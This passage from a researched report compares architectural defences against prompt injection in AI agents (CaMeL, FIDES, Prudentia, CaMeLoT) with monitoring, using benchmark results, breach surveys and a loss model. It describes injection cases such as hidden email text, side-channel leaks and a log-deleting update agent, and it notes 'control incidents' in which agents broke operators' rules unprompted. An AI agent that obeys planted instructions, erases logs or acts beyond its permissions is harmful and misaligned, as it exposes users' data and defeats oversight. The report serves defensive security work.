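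The system also has to combine labels when one value depends on several others. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for doing this in FIDES, a similar design from Microsoft. Anything derived partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted, and only people allowed to read every source may read the result. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

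FIDES applies two basic policies to these labels. It allows a tool call with serious consequences only if the decision to make the call, and the values passed to it, depend on trusted data alone. It allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient is permitted to read the data. The second policy would limit what an attacker could obtain through an injection, though it wouldn't prevent the injection by itself.

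### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Researchers plant instructions in the emails, files and web pages that an AI agent reads, then count how many tasks it completes and how many attacks succeed.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks and that no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. An undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also processed and produced almost three times as much text, which makes it more expensive to run.

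Costa and colleagues found a larger loss for FIDES, using an older model, GPT-4o. In the absence of attacks, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Setting | Undefended agent | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 48% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent and none against FIDES. With the policy checks turned off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so keeping untrusted text in placeholders stopped most attacks and the policies stopped the rest. The benchmark's own scoring recorded three successes even with the checks on. The researchers excluded these after inspecting them, partly because the benchmark counted some actions that the policies permit, such as sending a harmless Slack message. Their count of zero therefore means only that no attack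 broke the policies, and planted text could still have affected what the agent did.

A better model reduces the loss of usefulness. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Some of the remaining failures are by design, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which FIDES is meant to prevent.

AgentDojo may also overstate the performance of designs that fix their plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. It introduced 60 harder tasks that all require such changes and take about seven steps on average, instead of three or four. These tasks also contain helpful instructions from outsiders, such as a shopping site's request to log in before paying. CaMeL and other designs that depend on an initial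 plan completed far fewer of them. Brackley would have the same difficulty if a customer's email contained a legitimate instruction to request a delivery slot through a booking form.

These tests also used fixed attacks. Narisetty and colleagues warn that filters and specially trained models looked just as strong until researchers designed attacks against each defence. Most of the twelve defences then failed more than 90% of the time. Narisetty's team tried one adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks every tool call against a list of permissions. Fixed attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time with it. This is encouraging, but it covers one small model and one hand-written style of attack. Nobody has yet tested the whole group of designs with adaptive attacks.

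### What CaMeL does not guarantee

CaMeL restricts which actions an agent takes and where data goes, but it doesn't ensure that the data is accurate. Planted text could still make the quarantined model report the wrong route, and Brackley would send a quote for a journey nobody had requested. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that causes the model to produce an empty summary.

An assistant's choice of action can also leak information. Suppose its plan is to open an outside credit-checking site only when a customer has paid late. The site's owner can infer the late payment from the visit, even though the assistant sent no payment data. FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of leak. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated leaks through such side channels.

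The system treats the user's request as trusted, so a salesperson who pastes a stranger's text into the request gives that text control of the plan. Every later check then relies on labels that were wrong from the start.

Designers may deliberately weaken the guarantee to keep a system usable. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of these systems, notes that this happens often and recommends that reviewers examine the exceptions closely. FIDES, for example, can let a yes-or-no answer from untrusted text influence the plan. Each answer carries only one bit, too little to hold an instruction. But if a "yes" makes the assistant send a quote, an attacker can still make it send unwanted quotes.

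### Designs from 2026

Several designs from 2026 are intended to recover the lost usefulness or extend the checks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, which builds on FIDES and gives the planning model information about the policies so that it can avoid breaking them.

They also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to secure designs. Those tests let the undefended agent act without approval, but real products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person to approve most actions that change anything. When the researchers counted only tasks that an agent finished without needing approval, the results reversed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent without these protections finished 24% of the AgentDojo tasks this way, compared with 50% for FIDES and 59% for Prudentia. Secure designs can therefore save work for a company that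 would otherwise insist on approving everything, though a company that requires no approval would still find them restrictive.

Prudentia also lets a person endorse a whole email as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. At Brackley this could have been dangerous, because a salesperson who endorsed the email would also have endorsed its invisible white-on-white text. The researchers counted approvals without any attacks and assumed that a person would stop any harmful action, so they didn't test this weakness.

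CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks a whole plan before any step runs. CaMeL's policies look at one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the order of events. In CaMeLoT, a company can write such a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen. One of the researchers' examples says that, in every possible run of the plan, a computer may be cut off from the network only if the incident team has approved it:

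Always (isolated(host) ⇒ approved(host, isolation))

If a plan could break the rule, the checker returns the sequence of steps that would do so, and the planning model tries to repair the plan. This avoids running a plan that would fail at the last step. The checker can also reject safe plans, because it simplifies loops and includes some sequences that would never occur. CaMeL's own checks still run afterwards, since some labels are known only once the data arrives.

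*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the approach to agents that operate a computer using screenshots. The planning model writes a complete plan, including branches, before it receives any screenshots. A separate check stops the run if the quarantined model's input appears to have been tampered with. The fixed plan qualifies as architectural prevention, but the tampering check doesn't. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) would extend labels to an agent's long-term memory, so that confidential material from one conversation can't appear in another.

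### How common such limits are

Surveys contain little about designs like CaMeL, but several cover simpler controls. IBM reports that 97% of the organisations in its 2025 study that had a breach of AI models or applications had no AI access controls. In its 2026 study, it reports that 92% lacked "proper AI access controls". The fall could be due to chance, since about two of 78 affected organisations had controls in 2025 and about ten of 120 in 2026.

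IBM's announcements don't define these controls. *AI Governance Gaps Drive Record Breach Costs* (2026), by the data-security software vendor Kiteworks, takes them to mean basic measures such as role-based access or two-factor authentication. These measures restrict who may use an AI system, but they don't necessarily limit what the system can do once someone is using it. Brackley could have required both for its assistant, and the leak would have happened in the same way.

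In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Token Security, 66% of respondents said they had clear guardrails on what their agents may do, but only 11% automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope. Many organisations apparently write limits down without enforcing them. The 11% is an uncertain measure of how many prevent harm through system design, because it may include blocks that depend on an alert and may leave out companies whose agents lack the permissions to go beyond their task.

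In the same survey, 13% ran their agents fully autonomously, while 53% let agents handle low-risk tasks alone and had people review riskier actions. Human approval, which only partly passes the test, therefore seems much more common than automatic blocking.

### The missing comparison group

The 92% figure is evidence that access controls prevent AI breaches only if a smaller share of the organisations without an AI breach lacked controls. If 92% of those organisations lacked them too, the two groups would be identical in this respect.

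IBM's 2026 study may offer an indirect comparison. In a passage about keeping control over where AI systems run, IBM says that only 40% of organisations "reported using access controls on AI models and data". *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), an article in the trade magazine *Security Management*, puts this figure next to the 92% as though both came from one question. However, the 92% concerns "proper" controls, while the 40% concerns any use of them.

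Suppose that both figures do measure the same thing and that 20% of organisations had an AI breach. In a sample of 1,000, there would be 200 with an AI breach, of which 184 (92%) lacked controls:

| | AI breach | No AI breach | Total | Share with an AI breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 184 | 416 | 600 | 31% |
| With controls | 16 | 384 | 400 | 4% |

Organisations without controls would then have been almost eight times as likely to report an AI breach. But this result depends heavily on how many organisations had controls that counted as "proper". If 40% had some controls but only 10% had proper ones, 20% of organisations without proper controls would have reported a breach, compared with 16% of those with them. If only 8% had proper controls, the share would have been 20% in both groups.

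Even if the questions match, the comparison can't show that the controls prevented breaches. An organisation that restricts access to its AI probably also updates its software and trains its staff, and any of these habits might explain why it has fewer breaches. It may also use AI less. Hindsight could also affect the answers, since a company that has just had an AI breach is likely to conclude that its controls weren't proper.

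Timing could also exaggerate the gap. A company that added controls after its AI breach might count among both the 40% that use them now and the 92% that lacked them at the time.

The sample also included only organisations that had suffered a data breach, which could make controls look effective when they are not. Suppose that controls have no effect, and that every organisation has a 5% chance of an AI breach. Organisations without controls have a 15% chance of some other breach, independent of the first. Organisations with controls are mostly large companies with many more systems, so their chance of another breach is 50%. Among organisations that had any breach at all, 26% of those without controls and 10% of those with controls would have had an AI breach. The difference would arise only because large companies had so many other breaches.

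Unequal detection could instead make the gap look narrower than it is, as it may have done among the Israeli firms, if organisations with controls notice more of their AI breaches. IBM could remove one of these doubts by publishing how organisations that had no AI breach answered the same question about controls.

### Where designed limits fail

A limit is only as good as the policy behind it. Suppose Brackley allowed its assistant to email anyone in the company's address book, and its mail program automatically added anyone who emailed the company. The attacker would become a permitted recipient by sending the first email, and nobody would get an alert because the system would be working as designed. Labels can also fail without anyone noticing. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the released version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

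Somebody also has to write these policies and keep them up to date. Willison is enthusiastic about CaMeL but nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies, which he finds difficult even after two decades in the field. A supplier could provide sensible defaults, but it wouldn't know which of Brackley's files contain bank details.

Limits built into a company's own AI system don't cover shadow AI. Even if Brackley restricted its assistant perfectly, a clerk could still paste the customer file into a personal chatbot. Blocking unapproved AI services on the company's network would help, but it wouldn't cover the clerk's own phone. Fewer organisations now seem to check AI tools before staff use them. Security Management reports that 38% of the organisations in IBM's 2026 study required IT approval before deployment, down from 45% a year earlier.

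A compromised supplier can get around even a well-designed system. CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all assume that the tools are trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description, which the planning model reads and trusts. This gap is significant because IBM found in its 2026 study that compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins caused 27% of attacks on AI models and applications, the same share as cloud misconfigurations.

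In the Salesloft Drift case, the thief used stolen access tokens and did not need to trick the AI model, so separating instructions from data would have made no difference. Least privilege would have limited the theft, because the tokens would have exposed only the records the chat agent needed.

The remaining drawback is lost usefulness. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who acknowledge that their designs prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". This matters little for a narrow job, such as quoting prices from a list, but a salesperson who wants the assistant to "sort out whatever came in overnight" loses most of what made it attractive and may turn to a personal chatbot without Brackley's limits.

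## Does weak detection justify relying on prevention?

Limits on an AI system cost money and usefulness, so a company needs a reason to accept them. One possible reason is that it probably wouldn't notice a breach. That argument has four premises:

1. Many organisations would not notice an AI breach.
2. Response after discovery cannot limit harm that goes unnoticed.
3. Architectural prevention limits harm whether or not anybody notices the attack.
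4. Organisations can get this kind of prevention at an acceptable cost.

If all four premises are true, organisations should shift some of their reliance from detection to prevention. This is a good argument for adding limits, but a weak one for cutting back on monitoring. How far to shift depends on how many attacks the limits would block and how much a company saves by noticing the rest, which the premises don't establish.

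### Whether organisations would notice

The surveys usually cited as evidence that detection is weak record what respondents believe about their own companies, and most of the sponsors benefit if readers are alarmed. Check Point, for example, describes its respondents' uncertainty about suspected incidents as "evidence in itself" that many companies are not set up to detect threats to AI. That uncertainty could equally be evidence that many of the suspicions are wrong.

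But the premise holds without the surveys. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the Medicare breach when it happened, and a leak like Brackley's looks like ordinary work in the logs. Government agencies with no products to sell expect the same difficulty. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies helped write, describes a hypothetical company whose AI agent handles procurement. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

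Still, an organisation deciding whether to rely on prevention may be better at detecting breaches than many others. Hugging Face, for example, noticed its intruders within days. If Brackley staged 20 harmless breaches and its staff noticed 18, its detection would not be weak, at least for breaches of that kind, whatever the surveys had found elsewhere.

### When a response can still help

Nobody can respond to a breach they don't know about, so the second premise is hard to dispute. But how much a response would have helped varies between breaches. At Brackley, even an immediate alert would only have let the company warn its customers sooner.

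Other harm builds up slowly and is easier to undo. If planted text had made the assistant change Brackley's price list, the company would have lost a little on each quote. A manager who noticed after a week could have restored the old list and limited the loss to that week's quotes. After a year, the loss might have been fifty times as large.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. Brackley could use this classification to decide which actions to limit and which to monitor. Sending a file to a stranger is irreversible, so it needs a limit. Editing a price list is reversible if the company keeps old versions, so monitoring may be enough.

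Roi Karo, chief strategy officer at Check Point, argues that detection after an agent has acted "is not protection – it is a log entry". That is mostly true of Brackley's leak, but not of the altered price list. Karo's objection also differs from the argument in the four premises, because detection that comes too late would be a problem even if it caught every attack. A company can answer the argument from weak detection by improving its monitoring, but better monitoring doesn't answer Karo's objection when the harm takes only seconds.

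Monitoring can sometimes help before any harm occurs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C expects attackers will usually have to refine an injection before it works. Failed tool calls could therefore reveal an attack early. Suppose an attacker fails nine times before succeeding, and staff have a 20% chance of noticing each failure. Staff then have an 87% chance of noticing at least one failure before the attack succeeds.

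Limits make such failures easier to spot. If Brackley's assistant has no permission to open the customer file and no reason to try, a refused request for that file is a much clearer warning than an odd-looking email. But an attacker who subscribes to the same assistant can practise on their own copy, and Brackley would then see only the attack that works.

### Limits that fail unnoticed

Without detection, architectural prevention protects a company only while it works as intended, and the company may not notice when it fails. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a company that checks the permissions of an agent that handles customer support tickets only at start-up, instead of at every request. An attacker who compromises a connected scheduling tool can then use the old permissions to reach account functions, and move from there to the agents that handle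 billing and refunds. The company would believe its access controls were working until somebody investigated.

A badly designed limit can also let an agent destroy the evidence. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs software updates has permission to change almost any file. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both.

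A company can test an access limit without waiting for an attack, which is one response to the reasonable objection that only detection reveals when a limit has failed. Brackley's IT manager could use the assistant's account to try sending a customer file to an outside address. An access limit works the same way every time, so the result holds for that route until somebody changes the settings. A detector, by contrast, may catch one test attack and miss the next because the wording is different.

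Tests cover only the routes that somebody thinks of, though. Before EchoLeak became public, few companies would have checked whether their assistant could leak data through an image link. A company that relies on limits still needs monitoring to discover the routes it has missed. This monitoring can be narrower than looking for attacks. If Brackley's limits are supposed to keep bank details inside the company, a monitor can look for bank details leaving through the assistant. None should leave, so most alerts should mean either that a limit has failed or that the monitor has misread a number. This avoids much of the base-rate problem, in which false alarms outnumber real attacks.

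Limits on what agents can do can also protect monitoring. The agencies recommend that agents have no permission to change logs, and that a person approve any request to delete them. With those limits, the insider in their example would still have got the patch installed but would have failed to remove the evidence.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, likewise assumes that both detection and prevention can fail. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI. The document's ten voluntary practices include validating and securing the monitors, and verifying and strengthening containment before letting an agent resume work after an incident.

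### What limits cost

David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on the social network X. When a language model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading a stranger's email, Brackley's assistant would have no more access than the stranger. It could quote public prices but not open the customer file. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the rule's author acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

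Following government advice on agents would reduce their usefulness even more. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Brackley's assistant would not meet that condition once it could access bank details. David C is less restrictive, but also thinks a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is too high for the system.

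Limits can also be expensive to introduce. In Check Point's survey, 64% of respondents said their security architecture needed moderate or significant redesign to support AI. Check Point sells such redesigns, so it has an interest in that answer. In a finding less convenient for Check Point, 42% said employees bypass controls that slow them down. Some of those employees presumably turn to shadow AI, where their employer's limits don't apply.

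That gap may be growing. Cycode's *What the IBM 2026 cost of a data breach report means* (2026) gives figures from IBM's latest study that aren't in IBM's announcement. Shadow AI incidents affected 43% of the breached organisations, up from 20% a year earlier, while 21% had an incident involving their own AI models or applications. If the two kinds of incident were counted in a similar way, about twice as many organisations had incidents with unapproved tools as with approved ones. Some of the rise may have come from companies starting to look for shadow AI.

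Unknown systems escape most monitoring too. Data loss prevention software may detect a customer file being sent to an unapproved chatbot, but a company can also set the same software to block the file. Shadow AI is therefore a reason to search for unknown systems, not to prefer detection over prevention.

Some limits have almost no downside, such as denying access to the customer file to an assistant that only quotes prices. Brackley should accept those limits even if it thinks its monitoring is good.

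In IBM's 2026 study, incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million. That average is a poor guide to what a small freight company would lose, though it seems to justify much more expensive limits. It includes only organisations with breaches large enough for IBM to study, and IBM doesn't say how many there were. The number would be about 21 if injection made up the same share of attacks on AI as in 2025.

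### A model of yearly loss

A simple model shows when limits are worth more than better detection:

yearly loss = attempts × share not blocked × average loss per success

Suppose attackers make 10 attempts a year on a company's AI systems. The company's limits block 50% of them, so five succeed, and the company notices 30% of those. A breach costs $100,000 if the company notices it and $500,000 if it doesn't. The average loss per breach is 0.3 × $100,000 + 0.7 × $500,000, or $380,000, so five breaches cost $1.9 million a year.

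These inputs are invented. The table's last column changes only the loss from a noticed breach, raising it to $450,000, as might happen when data leaves within seconds and responding can prevent little of the loss.

| Change | Yearly loss if a noticed breach costs $100,000 | Yearly loss if a noticed breach costs $450,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.9 million | $2.43 million |
| Notice 60% of successes | $1.3 million | $2.35 million |
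| Block 60% of attempts | $1.52 million | $1.94 million |
| Block 80% of attempts | $0.76 million | $0.97 million |
| Block 80% and notice 60% | $0.52 million | $0.94 million |

With the original inputs, using limits to block 80% of attempts saves almost twice as much as detecting 60% of successful ones. But if the limits can block only 60% of attempts, better detection saves more. The two options save the same amount when the limits block about 66%. If a detected breach costs almost as much as an undetected one, that break-even point falls to about 52%.

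In the model, each extra attack that the company blocks saves it $380,000 if it notices 30% of breaches and $260,000 if it notices 60%. Weak detection therefore makes blocking about 50% more valuable in this example, but blocking would be worth a lot even with good detection.

Using both limits and monitoring saves $1.38 million, less than the sum of their separate savings ($1.74 million), because monitoring can't reduce the cost of breaches that the limits have already prevented. A company that already has strong limits should therefore expect less from new monitoring, and vice versa.

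The model leaves out what the measures cost. Blocking 80% of attempts saves $540,000 a year more than noticing 60% of successful ones, so limiting the AI system is the better choice only if the limits cost less than that amount on top of what monitoring would cost. The cost of the limits has to include the value of the work the system can no longer do.

Shadow AI can easily change whether prevention or detection works better. Suppose the limits block 90% of attempts on systems the company knows about, but three in ten attempts are on systems it doesn't know about. The limits then block only 63% of all attempts, and the yearly loss is about $1.41 million. Noticing 60% of all breaches would still be better, but the company would have to notice about 86% of breaches on known systems to reach that rate, because it would miss those on unknown ones.

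The attacks that get past the limits may also be harder to notice than the rest, because they stay within the agent's permissions. If the limits blocked 80% of attempts and the company noticed only 10% of the remainder, the yearly loss would be $0.92 million instead of $0.76 million. That is still less than with better detection alone, but staff could easily assume that few attacks were getting through because they noticed so few.

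Persistent attackers complicate the model further. If a filter has an 80% chance of blocking each attempt, an attacker who keeps trying needs five attempts on average to get through. Repeating an attack doesn't help against an access limit, because the limit stops a given kind of attack either every time or never. For an access limit, "80% blocked" means that 80% of attempts are of a kind the limit covers. This share may fall as attackers learn which kinds of attack still work.

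Attackers will probably make more attempts as AI makes attacks cheaper. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) describes intruders who use AI agents to attack more organisations, more quickly, with familiar techniques. The alert concerns attacks that use AI rather than attacks on AI, but the same tools could increase both. Doubling the number of attempts would double every figure in the table and leave the order unchanged, but both measures would be easier to justify.

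A company could replace the invented numbers with data of its own:

| Input | Data that would replace it |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Planted instructions found in a random sample of incoming messages, or a supplier's count across its customers |
| Share blocked | Staged attacks on the company's own systems, by testers who adapt to its limits |
| Share noticed | The same staged attacks, carried out without telling the monitoring team |
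| Loss if noticed or unnoticed | Insurance claims for similar breaches that companies discovered at different times, including customers' losses |
| Cost of the limits | Staff time, and the tasks that the AI system completes with and without them |

Small tests give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Suppose testers stage 20 attacks, the limits block ten, and staff notice three of the other ten. The best estimate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The company would know that its monitoring was imperfect, but not whether to buy better monitoring or better limits. Its estimate of losses would probably be even rougher, because few companies have had enough similar breaches to compare.

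### IBM's figures on the value of detection

IBM's annual study is the obvious place to look for the savings from noticing a breach. The $900,000 saving on breaches found internally, which IBM reported in 2025, is the difference between the highest and lowest of three averages:

| Who revealed the breach | Average cost, 2025 study |
|---|---|
| The organisation's own security team or tools | $4.18 million |
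| A harmless outsider | $4.43 million |
| The attacker | $5.08 million |

The comparison with outsiders is fairer, because extortion inflates the cost of breaches that attackers announce. It reduces the gap to $250,000.

Even the smaller gap may not be an effect of detection. IBM found that security teams took 172 days on average to identify the breaches they found themselves. Since these made up half of the total and the overall average was 181 days, the others must have taken about 190. Finding a breach 18 days sooner, after almost six months, seems unlikely to save $900,000. Companies that find their own breaches probably also have better backups, more staff and a practised response plan, any of which could lower the cost. The breaches may differ too, since a clumsy intruder is easier to notice and likely to do less damage.

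IBM's 2026 study put the mean time to identify and contain a breach at 247 days, six more than the year before. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) breaks this down into 183 days to identify the breach and 64 to contain it. The 2025 figures were 181 and 60, so most of the increase was in containment time, which better detection would not shorten.

The 247 days is an average, so it can't by itself show how much a shorter breach would save. SecureWorld also reports that breaches lasting less than 200 days cost $4.32 million on average and longer ones $5.65 million. The article attributes this difference almost entirely to how fast organisations found and closed the breach, and describes the breaches as otherwise the same kind. The published figures don't support that description, because complicated breaches seem to both last longer and cost more. In IBM's 2025 study, breaches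 of data spread across several types of storage lasted 276 days and cost $5.05 million, while those of data held on a company's own premises lasted 217 days and cost $4.01 million.

Differences in complexity alone could produce a gap of that size. Suppose half of all breaches are simple and cost $4 million, and half are complicated and cost $6 million, however long they last. If 80% of the simple ones and 20% of the complicated ones end within 200 days, short breaches cost $4.4 million on average and long ones $5.6 million. The gap is $1.2 million, close to the $1.33 million in IBM's study, even though ending a breach sooner saves nothing in this example.

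IBM's 2025 report shows why such comparisons need caution. The average breach cost was about $212,000 lower for organisations with software that collects and analyses security logs, and about $190,000 lower for those with identity and access management. These figures are too close to show whether detection or access limits save more. The cost was also about $197,000 lower for organisations with quantum security tools, which protect data against future computers that could break today's encryption. No attacker in the study is likely to have had such a computer. The organisations that bought these tools probably had large security budgets, which may also explain the savings linked to the other measures in the report.

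IBM acknowledges that its sample is not scientific, that it probably leans towards organisations with mature security programmes, and that factors it didn't measure may explain some results. A more important limitation for the model is that IBM's studies leave out breaches nobody noticed, so they can't provide the model's $500,000 figure or show whether the true figure is larger or smaller.

### What vendors and public bodies recommend

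Security companies tend to recommend the approach that they sell, though most recommend some of the alternative as well:

| Who | Main emphasis | What they sell |
|---|---|---|
| Check Point | Prevention first, with controls close to where people and agents use AI | Firewalls and other security products |
| HiddenLayer | Monitoring AI systems while they run | Protection for AI models, including runtime monitoring |
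| Kutscher, for Mandiant | Longer logs and detection of unusual behaviour | Incident response and security consulting, as part of Google Cloud |
| Cycode | Fixing weaknesses before software goes into use | A platform for securing software development |
| IBM | Faster repair after discovery, and AI in security work | Security software and services |
| David C, for the NCSC | Limits on what a system can do, then monitoring | Nothing |
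| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Several overlapping layers, including limits and monitoring | Nothing |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Technical controls, monitoring and checks on both | Nothing |

Check Point's "prevention" is broader than architectural prevention. It also includes real-time controls on prompts and data flows, and the company advises customers to inspect AI traffic more deeply. Controls that have to recognise a malicious prompt still depend on detection. Someone who accepts the four premises therefore has a reason to remove an agent's unnecessary permissions, but not necessarily to buy a product that screens its prompts.

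Mandiant's preferred detection method would work better for some AI breaches than others. Kutscher recommends looking for departures from normal behaviour, such as unusual bulk exports or suspicious use of access tokens. This method might well have caught the Salesloft Drift theft, which involved both. It would probably have missed Brackley's leak, because sending files to new contacts was normal there. Kutscher also recommends strict least privilege and isolated backups, so he isn't arguing for detection alone.

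Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from the same IBM study. SecureWorld concludes that the cost of a breach is now mainly a problem of speed, and that investment in detection and response pays for itself. Cycode concludes that reducing exposure early brings the biggest return, mainly on the evidence that breaches cost about $254,000 less at organisations that build security checks into software development. IBM executive Suja Viswesan emphasises the delay between discovery and repair. All three rely on comparisons between organisations that may differ in many other ways.

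Public bodies have no products to promote, but they have a reason to be cautious, because people are more likely to blame them for a breach than for the work that companies lose by following their advice. They favour limits on what a system can do, but don't suggest that these can replace monitoring. David C puts the most weight on safeguards that constrain the system and don't depend on a language model. He also recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs. He tells readers to be wary of any product whose seller claims that it can "stop" prompt injection.

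David C draws on the history of SQL injection, an older attack on databases through web forms. He dates its peak to around 2010 and credits the later decline to better defaults and design. This history supports prevention, but his main point is that the same fix isn't available inside a language model.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against relying on any single security mechanism. They describe monitoring and human oversight as "essential prerequisites" for using agents, and also recommend least privilege, isolation and human approval for high-impact actions. They list dozens of measures but don't rank these limits above or below monitoring, so a company that can't afford every measure has to set its own priorities.

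The newest US guidance, from NIST, NSA and CISA, is less useful to a company like Brackley. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although they say it may also apply to those that deploy them. It deals with "control incidents", in which an agent breaks its operator's rules without instructions from anyone. The definition includes what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, but it excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it doesn't cover a prompt injection like the one at Brackley.
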